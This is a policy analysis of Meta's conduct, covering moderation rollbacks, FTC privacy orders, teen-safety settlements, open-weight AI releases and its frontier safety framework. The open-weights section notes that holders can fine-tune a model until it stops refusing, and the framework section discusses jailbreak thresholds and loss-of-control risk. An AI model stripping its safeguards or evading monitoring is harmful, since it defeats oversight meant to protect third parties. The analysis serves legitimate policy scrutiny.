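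By the middle of 2026, about 1 view in 490 was of violent or graphic content, compared with 1 in 1,500 before the changes. The whole increase can't fairly be blamed on the January announcement, because new labelling can raise the measured figure without any change in what people see, and Meta had already reported one such rise in 2024. But looser enforcement caused at least some of the increase. Meta said that prevalence rose in the second quarter of 2025 "as a result of changes we made to reduce mistakes". It took steps to limit the damage, and prevalence fell at the end of the year after further adjustments to its detection software.

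Prevalence can't show the effect of the new rules on hateful conduct, because Meta measures violations against whatever rules are in force. If Meta allows an insult against immigrants, views of that insult no longer count toward prevalence, however many people see it.

In *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, outside researchers report that violent threats against American politicians surged on Facebook in the six months after the change. The change may have contributed, but a new administration took office in the same period, so threats might have become more common anyway.

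### How often and how fast notes appear

Meta began testing Community Notes in the United States in March 2025. Three weeks later it started showing notes to the public and shut down the American fact-checking programme, the Buenos Aires Times (2026) reported. By that September, about 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, and Meta had published about 6 percent of them.

A year later, Meta counted more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and said that over 200 million Americans had seen a note in July 2026. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) contrasts the 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content in the European Union that carried a fact-check label in 2025. Mündges argues from the fact-checkers' side, and the two figures aren't directly comparable. The European figure includes copies of the same claim,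 which software can label automatically, though a note can also appear on several copies of a post if contributors agree. Still, the gap is so large that it probably reflects a real advantage of automatic matching.

Meta replied to critics that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under the old programme. Even if that is true, they are mostly different posts from the ones fact-checkers flag. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* looked at Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a note on only 3.0 percent, compared with 20.5 percent on X. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. Only one agency selected these posts, but corrections matter most for claims like these.

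Research on X, which is more extensive, suggests why so many posts go without notes. According to studies cited by the Oversight Board, only 8.3 percent of proposed notes on X were published. In one study, 74 percent of misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note never showed it. Estimates of the average delay before a note appears range from 26 to 66 hours, and by then most of a viral post's audience has already seen it. During the 2024 riots in the English town of Southport, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, and only one of those posts received a note.

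The same research also found strengths. Some studies suggest that people trust notes more than fact-checkers' warnings, and that a note, once it appears, can substantially reduce how far a misleading post spreads. But contributors often cite professional fact-checkers as their sources, so the notes may get worse if Meta stops paying for fact-checking.

### The Oversight Board's criticism

In April 2025, the Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which operates independently, criticised the January changes in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. It objected that Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without saying publicly whether it had first studied the risks to human rights. The Board asked Meta to examine how the new rules on hateful conduct might affect immigrants. Meta listed its response as "Assessing Feasibility" in *Criticism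 of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle*.

Meta later told the Board that, to prepare for Community Notes in the United States, it had reviewed academic studies of X's system and similar algorithms, including research on their accuracy and on whether Americans considered them legitimate. Meta did not indicate that any of this research concerned harm to human rights.

Meta has been more careful abroad. It asked the Oversight Board for advice before expanding Community Notes, and in September 2026 it began tests in 16 Latin American countries where fact-checking continues and users cannot yet see the notes. If the tests go well, it plans to phase out fact-checking there too. The Oversight Board (2026) urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement, and said it was still waiting for Meta's criteria for moving from testing to a full launch. Mündges adds that Meta has not said what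 result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

### Whether the safeguards lasted

Supporters say the January changes corrected an error. The R Street Institute's *Meta’s bet on decentralized moderation could be working* calls the early results "a compelling case for decentralized moderation". This view is at least partly right about wrongful removals, which were a serious problem. Meta made its removals somewhat more accurate, but it also let through more violent content. The view is much less convincing on fact-checking. Meta closed the American programme after testing its replacement for only three weeks, and the replacement still misses most of the false claims in the one comparison available.

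In 2022, Meta boasted of having built the industry's largest fact-checking network, with more than 90 partner organisations. The programme was voluntary in the United States, so Zuckerberg could end it whenever he chose, just as a company can weaken its own AI safety pledges. Meta kept fact-checking elsewhere, but the Oversight Board cites news reports that the company renewed the contracts for 2026 with less money. European regulation may have helped preserve the programme in the EU, but it can't explain why the programme also continued in Latin America.

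Meta kept looking for terrorist content and child exploitation, and it kept hiding bullying from teenagers without waiting for anyone to report it. These safeguards had support from both American parties, and dozens of states were suing Meta over harm to teenagers. Fact-checking, however, had become a partisan issue, and the Republicans, who opposed it, had just won the 2024 election.

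## What the FTC order, the verdicts and the settlements changed

Meta dropped fact-checking in the United States, but it cannot as easily drop a duty that a regulator or court enforces. It has been under a consent order on privacy since 2012, and in 2026 juries, judges and state governments added detailed rules for its products and billions of dollars in penalties. If these measures have changed how Meta behaves, its older record is a poorer guide to what it will do next.

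### The 2012 order and how Facebook allegedly broke it

The FTC first accused Facebook in 2011 of deceiving its users. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, recalls that the complaint had eight counts. Among other things, Facebook had allegedly made private friend lists public and shared personal information with advertisers after promising not to. Facebook denied wrongdoing but agreed to an order that mainly required it to stop misrepresenting how it protected people's information, get their express consent before overriding their privacy settings, and run a privacy programme that an outside firm would assess every two years.

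The order also allowed the FTC to seek a fine for each further violation, up to $42,530 by 2019.

That year the government alleged that Facebook had broken the order by misleading users about how to control their data, misrepresenting what it made available to other companies, and failing to run a reasonable privacy programme (FTC, *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, 2025). Most of this concerned the sharing of friends' data with apps, but the government also alleged that Facebook had implied users could choose to turn on face recognition when it was already on by default. It separately charged Facebook under general consumer law with collecting phone numbers for account security without saying that it would also use them for advertising.

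During these failures, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's privacy programme under the 2012 order. Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, warned that assessors often lack independence from the companies that pay them.

### The terms of 2019

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter 20-year order, which took effect in April 2020 after a federal judge approved the settlement. The new order required a privacy review of every new or modified product, which works like this:

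1. Before a launch, staff assess the privacy risks. They record the safeguards they chose and any others that would have reduced the risks but that they did not adopt.
2. Compliance officers combine these records into a quarterly report for Zuckerberg and the outside assessor. The FTC can ask to see it.
3. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers separately certify to the FTC each quarter that the privacy programme complies with the order.
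4. The assessor does its own tests, meets a privacy committee of the board every quarter without Facebook's managers, and reports to the FTC every two years.

Several of the order's terms limit Zuckerberg's power. He can't dismiss the compliance officers, and a false certification exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties. Only independent directors can sit on the privacy committee. Removing one for good-faith work takes two thirds of the shareholder votes, which is more than he controls, according to *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons* (Simons, Phillips and Wilson, 2019). The FTC can also dismiss the assessor, so it could remove a firm that is too easy on Meta.

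But the order is about privacy. It did not require Facebook to ask whether a product might harm a teenager's mental health, so it had little bearing on decisions such as whether to hide like counts.

### The two dissents

The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two. Chopra voted against it because he thought Facebook's advertising business had caused the violations and the order did not change that business. He said Facebook could still decide how much information to collect "as long as it creates a paper trail". He objected that the settlement gave the company's officers and directors immunity, although Facebook had resisted providing documents from Zuckerberg's files. He also pointed out that the majority cited no estimate of what Facebook had gained by breaking the earlier order, so nobody could say whether the $5 billion penalty exceeded that gain.

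The other dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, would rather have taken Facebook to court, MIT Technology Review reported. She feared the settlement "leaves the American public vulnerable", according to Common Dreams (2019).

Simons and his colleagues replied that a court would have given the FTC less. The largest penalty a court had awarded in a contested FTC consumer protection case was $168 million, against the television company Dish Network. They also argued that only Congress could set general limits on how much data companies collect. They were probably right that no judge would have redesigned Facebook's board. They also thought it "highly unlikely" that any judge would come remotely close to $5 billion. That forecast looks weaker now, because in 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay five times as much, though he was applying a different law and an appeal court may reduce the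 sum.

### The FTC's allegations of 2023

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had again failed to keep its promises. The new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme between October 2020 and April 2021 that together posed substantial risks. The FTC also alleged that apps could keep receiving people's data after those people had not used them for 90 days, despite Meta's assurances. It also alleged that Messenger Kids, a chat app for children, had let children talk to contacts their parents had not approved. Meta answered that these findings were inaccurate or incomplete.

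This evidence is too weak to support the conclusion of the privacy group EPIC and its allies that the 2020 order had been ineffective. The errors in Messenger Kids dated from 2017 to 2019, before the order, and the assessor was describing a programme less than a year old. The assessor also found and reported the gaps, which counts in the order's favour. Later assessments would show whether Meta fixed them, but the public hasn't seen those.

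The FTC proposed much tougher rules. They would have barred Meta from using minors' data to target advertising or feed its algorithms, and from launching any new product until the assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The launch ban would have given a company that wants to release products quickly a strong reason to close the gaps.

None of this has happened, because Meta and the FTC have since been arguing about who may change the order. Meta says only a federal court can. The FTC rejected that argument in January 2025. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican who became chairman later that month, agreed with much of the FTC's reasoning in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), so the dispute is not simply partisan. But in May 2025 a federal appeals court revived Meta's challenge and sent it back to Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the 2020 settlement,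 according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. Under the legal blog Notice & Comment's interpretation, the ruling means that courts can enforce the terms but the FTC cannot modify them by itself.

A second suit, in which Meta claims that the FTC's procedure is unconstitutional, has been on hold since July 2025 (Mealey's, *Judge Stays FTC, Meta Dispute Over Privacy Consent Order Changes*, 2025). In November 2026, Meta's lawyer was still telling a federal judge that only that judge's court had jurisdiction (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). Nobody has ruled on whether the FTC's allegations are true, three and a half years after it made them.

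### Automated risk reviews

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90 percent of Meta's product risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously examined most new features. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has done so.

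Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex problems. But the documents showed it was also considering automating decisions in sensitive areas, including risks to young people and AI safety.

There is a reasonable case for automating part of this work. Meta changes its products constantly, and software can check a minor update against known rules faster and perhaps more consistently than a tired reviewer. But the software depends on answers from people who want to launch the product, and an experienced reviewer might ask about a danger that the questionnaire does not mention. Automated reviews can still produce all the records a regulator wants to see, which makes Chopra's remark about a paper trail more apt than it was in 2019.

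### The child safety verdicts

In New Mexico's child safety case, the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in March 2026, and the judge added $567 million in August, for a total of $942 million.

The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and Google together, and both companies said they would appeal. The award is tiny for companies of this size, but many other people have brought similar claims. If 10,000 of them (a hypothetical number) each won $6 million, the total would be $60 billion, roughly Meta's profit for 2025. The case could therefore influence Meta much more than the award itself does, if the verdict survives appeal.

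### The settlement with the states

On 26 August 2026, just over a week into a trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia for up to $17.1 billion. The company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. A separate agreement with Texas brings the potential total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). New Mexico and Florida did not take part.

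Only $12 billion of Meta's settlement is guaranteed (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap are required to adopt equivalent rules for teenagers and make comparable payments. Meta would then also have to extend its night-time block on teenagers' use and tighten their daily time limit.

This condition suits Meta, which would otherwise risk losing teenagers to apps with looser rules. On the day of the settlement, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. The condition may also be good for teenagers, since a limit on Instagram does little for someone who then opens TikTok. It also gives the states a financial incentive of about $5 billion to pursue Meta's rivals.

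The product changes are more specific than anything in the FTC's orders. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026) lists a two-hour daily limit for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and no notifications at night. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers by default, bar them from using cosmetic-surgery filters and let them choose a feed not personalised by an algorithm. Within a year it must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy.

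Two of these rules reverse decisions that Meta's leaders made in 2020, when they allowed the surgery filters back and shelved the plan to hide likes by default. Meta's staff had argued for both protections, and neither was technically difficult. Law360's *Florida AG Seeks To Force Meta To Curb Addictive Features* reported that Florida's attorney general similarly argued that the settlement proves Meta can provide age checks and limits on addictive features, and asked a state court to impose them.

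An independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of attorneys general must both approve, will check whether Meta complies. The auditor can see raw data and internal documents, question staff, and take concerns directly to the committee. Meta must write a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the Integrity Institute, a group of specialists in platform safety, welcomed the audits but regretted that the public is unlikely to see the data.

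Critics disagree about what is wrong with the deal. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, noted that it leaves infinite scroll in place. Others thought it relied too much on parents. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Greene (2026) argued in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens* that it was bad for all internet users, especially teenagers. To tell teenagers from adults, Meta has to check the ages of adults too, which may mean collecting more information about them. The attorneys general also seem to want more, since nearly all of them urged Congress two months later to strengthen online protections for minors, according to Law360's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*.

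### New Mexico's $25 billion privacy judgment

New Mexico sued Meta in 2021 over Cambridge Analytica and later added claims about content moderation. Six other states settled similar suits as part of the August agreement, but New Mexico went to trial. On 25 September 2026 the jury found 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders misleading, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026).

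The number of violations was far larger, more than 43 million, because the jury counted everyone in the audience for each misleading statement. The audience was Facebook's users in New Mexico for some statements and the state's whole population of 2.1 million for others. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, and Judge Francis Mathew calculated that this justified a penalty of more than $219 billion. On 21 October he reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The money would go to the state's schools.

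Meta had asked for a cap of $3.45 billion. It argued that a much larger sum would violate its right to due process, that it does not sell user data, and that the state had not proved that the statements misled or harmed anyone. Its lawyers also said the law does not protect people who weren't using Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). After the order, Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the case an attempt to "impose a tax on speech" and said Meta was confident it would win on appeal.

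Meta has a good argument that the penalty is too large. The judgment comes to almost $12,000 for every resident of New Mexico. At that rate, a judgment covering the whole United States would be about $4 trillion, roughly twice what Meta is worth. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Jones, 2026) reports that legal experts also see a strong basis for a reduction. But one law professor told The Straits Times that, because of how New Mexico's law is written, the penalty's size does not automatically mean a court could overturn it. A reduction would also leave in place the jury's main finding, that Meta misled people, unless the appeal court rejected that as well.

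### The sums compared with Meta's income

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $200.97 billion and an operating profit of $83.28 billion for 2025. The table compares the FTC penalty with Meta's 2018 revenue and every other sum with its 2025 revenue.

| Payment | Sum | Share of a year's revenue | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC penalty, 2019 | $5 billion | 9% | 33 days |
| Los Angeles verdict (with Google) | $6 million | 0.003% | 16 minutes |
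| New Mexico, child safety | $942 million | 0.5% | 41 hours |
| States' settlement, guaranteed part | $12 billion | 6% | 22 days |
| States' settlement, maximum | $17.1 billion | 8.5% | 31 days |
| New Mexico, privacy | $25 billion | 12% | 45 days |

Comparing the penalties with Meta's revenue understates them, because Meta has to pay its costs out of that revenue. If the New Mexico judgments and the Los Angeles verdict survive in full, they and the guaranteed part of the settlement will cost Meta about $38 billion, or 46 percent of its 2025 operating profit. Few companies would treat that as minor, but Meta can afford it. It expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital investment in 2026, largely for AI.

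Facebook's share price rose when news of the FTC's fine leaked in 2019. Meta's shares were up 2 percent after the $25 billion order and rose by as much as 7 percent after the quarterly results that evening, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). These gains are some evidence that the penalties don't hurt Meta, but not the proof that critics take them to be, because a share price responds to surprises. Investors may have expected a worse outcome, because New Mexico had asked for at least $35 billion, or they may expect the appeal to succeed.

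### Evidence that Meta changed its conduct

A penalty deters a company only if the company expects to lose more by misbehaving than it gains. Suppose a practice earns $10 billion and carries a one in four chance of a $25 billion penalty (invented figures). The expected penalty is $6.25 billion, so a company that cared only about money would continue the practice. Delay weakens deterrence further. New Mexico's judgment came more than a decade after apps collected the data, and Meta will not pay while it appeals, although interest is accruing.

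Meta's staff weighed penalties against gains in this way for scam advertising, and the company rushed to verify its advertisers in Taiwan when the fines would have exceeded its profit. This suggests that penalties change Meta's behaviour when they are likely, prompt and larger than the gain. The FTC's $5 billion penalty may have met none of these conditions, because it came years after the conduct and nobody published an estimate of the gain.

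The evidence on imposed procedures is mixed. The 2012 order failed to stop Facebook from sharing friends' data with apps. The 2020 order gave outsiders a better view of the privacy programme and probably prevented some violations, but prevented violations can't be observed, and there is no similar company without an order to compare Meta with. Meta's automation of risk reviews shows that it has some freedom to change the procedure while the order is in force.

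The settlement with the states is the best evidence so far that legal pressure can change Meta's products. James Steyer, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said it proved that "the prospect of paying real money works." Meta had resisted some of these changes for six years and accepted them just over a week into a trial. The company says the agreement builds on longstanding efforts to support teenagers and parents. This is partly true, because it had introduced Teen Accounts two years earlier, but it did so under the threat of the same lawsuit.

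Specific rules like these are also easier to enforce than a duty to run a good privacy programme, because any teenager can see whether Instagram still shows like counts, while only insiders and the assessor can judge whether a privacy review was careful. But Meta can apply the rules only to users it knows are teenagers, and many teenagers have registered as adults. How many teenagers the settlement protects will therefore depend largely on the age checks Meta must have ready within a year.

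## Whether releasing open-weight models resembles opening the developer platform

The settlement with the states can change Instagram because Meta runs it. Meta doesn't run the copies of its AI models that other people have downloaded, so even a court order could not make it repair them. Facebook had a similar problem in December 2015, when it demanded that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica delete data already on their computers.

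This suggests an argument against Meta's open-weight releases, because the company has already tried giving outsiders something valuable and trusting them to follow its rules, and it went badly. Few people seem to have made the argument in full. Two senators came close in a letter to Zuckerberg about Meta's first LLaMA model (U.S. Senate, 2023). They noted that Meta was under an FTC consent order and asked whether it had changed how it shared "AI models and other data", but they did not mention Cambridge Analytica. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, bases his distrust of Zuckerberg's AI plans on other parts of the record, mainly feed ranking and harm to teenagers. Mike Masnick discusses outside developers in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), but he complains that Facebook shut them out and sued those who built on its service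 without permission.

### The two systems side by side

| | Graph API, 2010–2015 | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| What Meta hands over | Data about users and their friends | A trained model |
| Who gets it | Registered developers | Anyone who downloads it |
| Terms | Platform rules that barred selling the data | A licence, which may restrict some uses |
| What Meta can observe | Every request for data | Little or nothing after the download |
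| Who checks compliance | Facebook, weakly | Usually nobody |
| What Meta can take back | Future access, but not stored copies | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

Open weights are even harder to police than the Graph API was. Every request from an app went through Facebook's servers, so the company could spot apps that asked for too much data. A downloaded model needs no connection to Meta, so its user can ask it anything without Meta knowing. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters but can run on two Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

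Someone with the weights can also change the model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they often add filters to the versions they host. Someone running their own copy can leave out the filters and train the model further until it stops refusing. Lawfare points out that outsiders can't retrain Llama from scratch, because Meta has not published the training data, but they can alter the weights. Most people do this for ordinary reasons, such as adapting a model to medical or legal work. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced tools for training it further.

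### The first LLaMA and the senators' letter

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. Meta said access would help them work on problems such as bias and misinformation. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senators who wrote to Zuckerberg that June, thought Meta should have expected this. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own systems instead. They also objected that LLaMA had few safeguards. It would write a note asking someone for money while posing as their son, which ChatGPT refused to do.

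Meta made much the same mistake with LLaMA as with Kogan's app. It vetted people before giving them access but had little control over what they did afterwards. But LLaMA was Meta's own work. According to its research paper, Meta trained it without proprietary data, and if so, the leak did not expose Facebook users' private data. The misuse that the senators could point to was also fairly minor, such as automated conversations on Tinder. They mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA. The researchers took Alpaca down, partly because it gave false answers, but nobody could withdraw LLaMA itself after the leak.

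In their letter, the senators accused Meta of releasing the model without "any meaningful risk assessment". They based this on how little Meta had published about any assessment, but it may have done more privately. Experts told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI, and Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science.

Fortune (2023) reported that six weeks after the letter, Meta made LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, free to the public for research and commercial use. Meta had responded to the failure of its vetting by dropping it, the reverse of what Facebook did in 2014 when it restricted access to friends' data. There was a case for this, since vetting that fails within days protects hardly anyone, and the senators accepted that openness helps outsiders find flaws and keeps a few companies from dominating AI. But hosting the model for researchers, as the senators had suggested,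 would have kept it under Meta's control.

### A Chinese military chatbot

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted a Llama model into a chatbot for military questions. Meta replied that the army had no permission to use its models and that its terms forbade such use.

Meta's terms failed more plainly here than in the LLaMA leak, because they explicitly prohibited this use and still didn't prevent it. Facebook had at least been able to remove Kogan's app, but Meta had no comparable way to cut off access to the model. However, the report did not establish that the army had used the chatbot or that Llama had given it an important advantage. The researchers had used an old and fairly small model, and Chinese companies were by then publishing their own open models.

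Meta no longer attaches use restrictions to all its models. Muse Glimmer, a small model it released in August 2026, comes under the Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). This standard software licence does not limit what people use the product for, so a military chatbot built on Glimmer would apparently not break it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Cambridge Analytica affair was a scandal largely because Facebook had told people they controlled who saw their information. Publishing model weights doesn't give anyone access to a friend's profile, and it breaks no promise of that kind. The people at risk are third parties, such as someone who loses money to a scam written with the model's help, and many of them will never have used a Meta product. Meta can't ask for their consent because nobody knows in advance who they will be. The charge of deception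 is therefore much weaker for open weights, although Meta still has a duty to avoid endangering strangers.

Open weights also have benefits that the Graph API lacked. Outside researchers can examine a model for flaws and publish improvements. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg writes that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had recently relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident.

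Because Meta cannot recall a model it has released, it also cannot cut off the developers who use it. Developers who had built products on friends' data lost access when Facebook tightened its rules, but anyone who has downloaded Llama can keep running it after Meta moves on to other models. Masnick's complaint about Facebook shutting people out therefore hardly applies to models Meta has already published, though Meta can decide not to publish the next one.

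Perhaps the most important difference is marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what would have happened anyway. Only Facebook could supply this kind of data about its users' friends in bulk, so the exposure came almost entirely from its own decisions. The harm added by an open model depends on what rivals already offer. To use invented figures, if 1,000 fraudsters use an open model from Meta and 900 of them would otherwise have used an equally good Chinese one, Meta's release has added 100 fraudsters. In *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash*, Siegler describes Chinese open models in 2026 as close to the frontier, so a somewhat weaker American one may add little risk.

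However, this defence ignores the combined effect of several releases. If three companies publish equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own release made almost no difference, even though the fraudsters would have had no such model if all three had held back. The defence also weakens the further a model is ahead of other open models. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, which does not rule out better Chinese ones.

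Zuckerberg's broader argument for openness, quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, is that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can keep bad actors in check. This is plausible for cybersecurity, because defenders can use a model to find a hole and patch it before anyone attacks. It is less convincing for biological weapons, since a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a software patch. Zuckerberg proposes addressing that threat by controlling dangerous physical materials and speeding up the approval of new treatments. He also writes that such attacks have been rare so far, and that society should adjust its strategy if harmful cases begin to appear.

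That plan is workable for a model that Meta hosts, because Meta can change or withdraw the model. With open weights, Meta could adjust only later releases. Facebook was in the same position with friends' data, so the developer platform is a useful precedent on this point, though the two products have little else in common.

### From open to closed and partly back

Meta never promised to publish every model. According to Fortune (2024), it said in April 2024 that it would decide after safety testing whether to release its largest Llama 3 model. It published a model of that size in July. Zuckerberg wrote that year that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", but he said on a podcast that a big change in capabilities might make it unsafe to publish a model. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about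 what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025).

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | For approved researchers, but leaked within days |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | No decision announced at launch |
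| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (version 1.2) | Open |

Meta is publishing weights again, but not those of its best models. Glimmer has only 30 billion parameters, and by the time Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2, it had already released two stronger models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, writes that Meta's record "splits by size". Siegler expects Meta to keep the weights of Muse Wonder private and use the model to train a smaller one for the public.

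### Learning, competition or both

Competition explains the timing well. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, because the company did not depend on selling access to models. Meta then began to prioritise proprietary models that it could charge for, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that when Meta returned to open weights, Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers so that open models could compete better with Chinese ones. Siegler doubts that Meta would be talking much about openness if it were in the lead. Masnick agrees with Zuckerberg about the value of open models but thinks he is promoting them because he is losing the AI race.

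Zuckerberg's statements also fit a commercial explanation. He once argued that publishing a model gives away little advantage, because competitors are never far behind. In August 2026 he wrote that even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable". Someone who believed both would sell the newest models and publish an older one, which is roughly what Meta does now.

European law gives Meta little reason to open its best models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not those that carry systemic risk, which are likely to include frontier models.

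Safety alone explains Meta's choices poorly, and the commercial explanation accounts for them more simply. Meta kept the weights of the first Muse Spark closed in April, even though its own figures placed the model fourth on one index of AI capability, with 52 points against 57 for the leaders. Six months later, it released the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark Open. If the April model was too dangerous to open, something must have made the October one safe enough. Rivals' open models had improved in the meantime, which lowered the marginal risk, and Meta had given Muse Spark Open additional safety training because its weights would be public. Those changes may have been enough.

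Meta seems to have learned something about how to release a model. In 2023 the senators found no sign in LLaMA's paper that Meta had considered the ethics of making the model public. Meta tested Muse Spark Open against its own thresholds for severe risks before releasing it. Zuckerberg has also said that Meta's independent directors will have the power to approve its safety criteria for releases. By offering a model as a service before publishing the weights, Meta can see how people misuse the model while it can still fix problems, even if its reasons for waiting are commercial. Facebook did the opposite with the Graph API, giving apps broad access first and restricting it only later.

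Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open before the full evaluation report, which it said would be "available soon". If outside experts find a serious mistake in that report, Meta can correct its next model but cannot recall this one.

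## How Meta has handled AI risk so far

Meta uses its frontier safety framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to publish one, and it released the first version, the Frontier AI Framework, on 3 February 2025, a week before the deadline. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, an early forum post about it, noted that it lacked detail on how Meta assesses risk. In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework with a longer one, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

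### What the framework covers

Meta starts from the disasters it wants to prevent and works backwards to what a model would have to be able to do.

| Domain | Outcomes Meta wants to prevent |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Much cheaper attacks on company networks; automated discovery and use of serious unknown flaws in popular software; fraud on a far larger scale |
| Chemical and biological | Low-skilled people get known weapons of medium impact; skilled groups get high-impact ones; skilled groups develop new biological weapons |
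| Loss of control | Meta can no longer judge before release whether a model is safe; Meta can no longer monitor a model in use |

An outcome qualifies only if Meta can trace a plausible path to it, nobody could cause it today without general-purpose AI, and the damage would be devastating and either immediate or impossible to repair.

That last condition excludes most of the harms in Meta's record. Hatred of the Rohingya built up over years, and whatever Instagram does to teenagers' mental health is gradual too. Meta says it handles slower harms through other processes. That division is reasonable, but Meta could follow the framework perfectly and still repeat its social media mistakes with chatbots.

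### From a test result to a release

For each frontier model, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Staff compare the planned model with similar ones and work out which attacks or failures it might make possible.
2. They test it, usually without safeguards, and try to get the best performance they can out of it.
3. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate the danger as moderate or lower, high, or critical.
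4. If the rating is high or critical, staff add safeguards and test whether they work.
5. The two officials review the remaining risk. They can approve the release, ask for more tests or demand better safeguards.

A model is "high" risk if releasing it could be a material factor in one of the disasters. It is "critical" if just continuing to develop it could be a material factor, or if its release would be the essential factor and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting.

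For hacking, Meta begins with simple exercises, such as breaking into a single machine, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent of them in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. This is a cautious trigger, because a model that succeeds on only 13 percent of its attempts would usually solve an exercise at least once in ten:

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

A model that reaches the trigger counts as high risk until Meta has tested it on harder tasks, such as getting through a corporate network without setting off an alarm.

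Meta's example of an adequate safeguard is much less demanding. On BioTIER, a set of dangerous biology questions, a model must respond safely to at least 80 percent of the questions, and to at least 40 percent when users try common tricks to get around its refusals. A model could respond unsafely to 60 percent of the questions when users try these tricks and still pass. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them.

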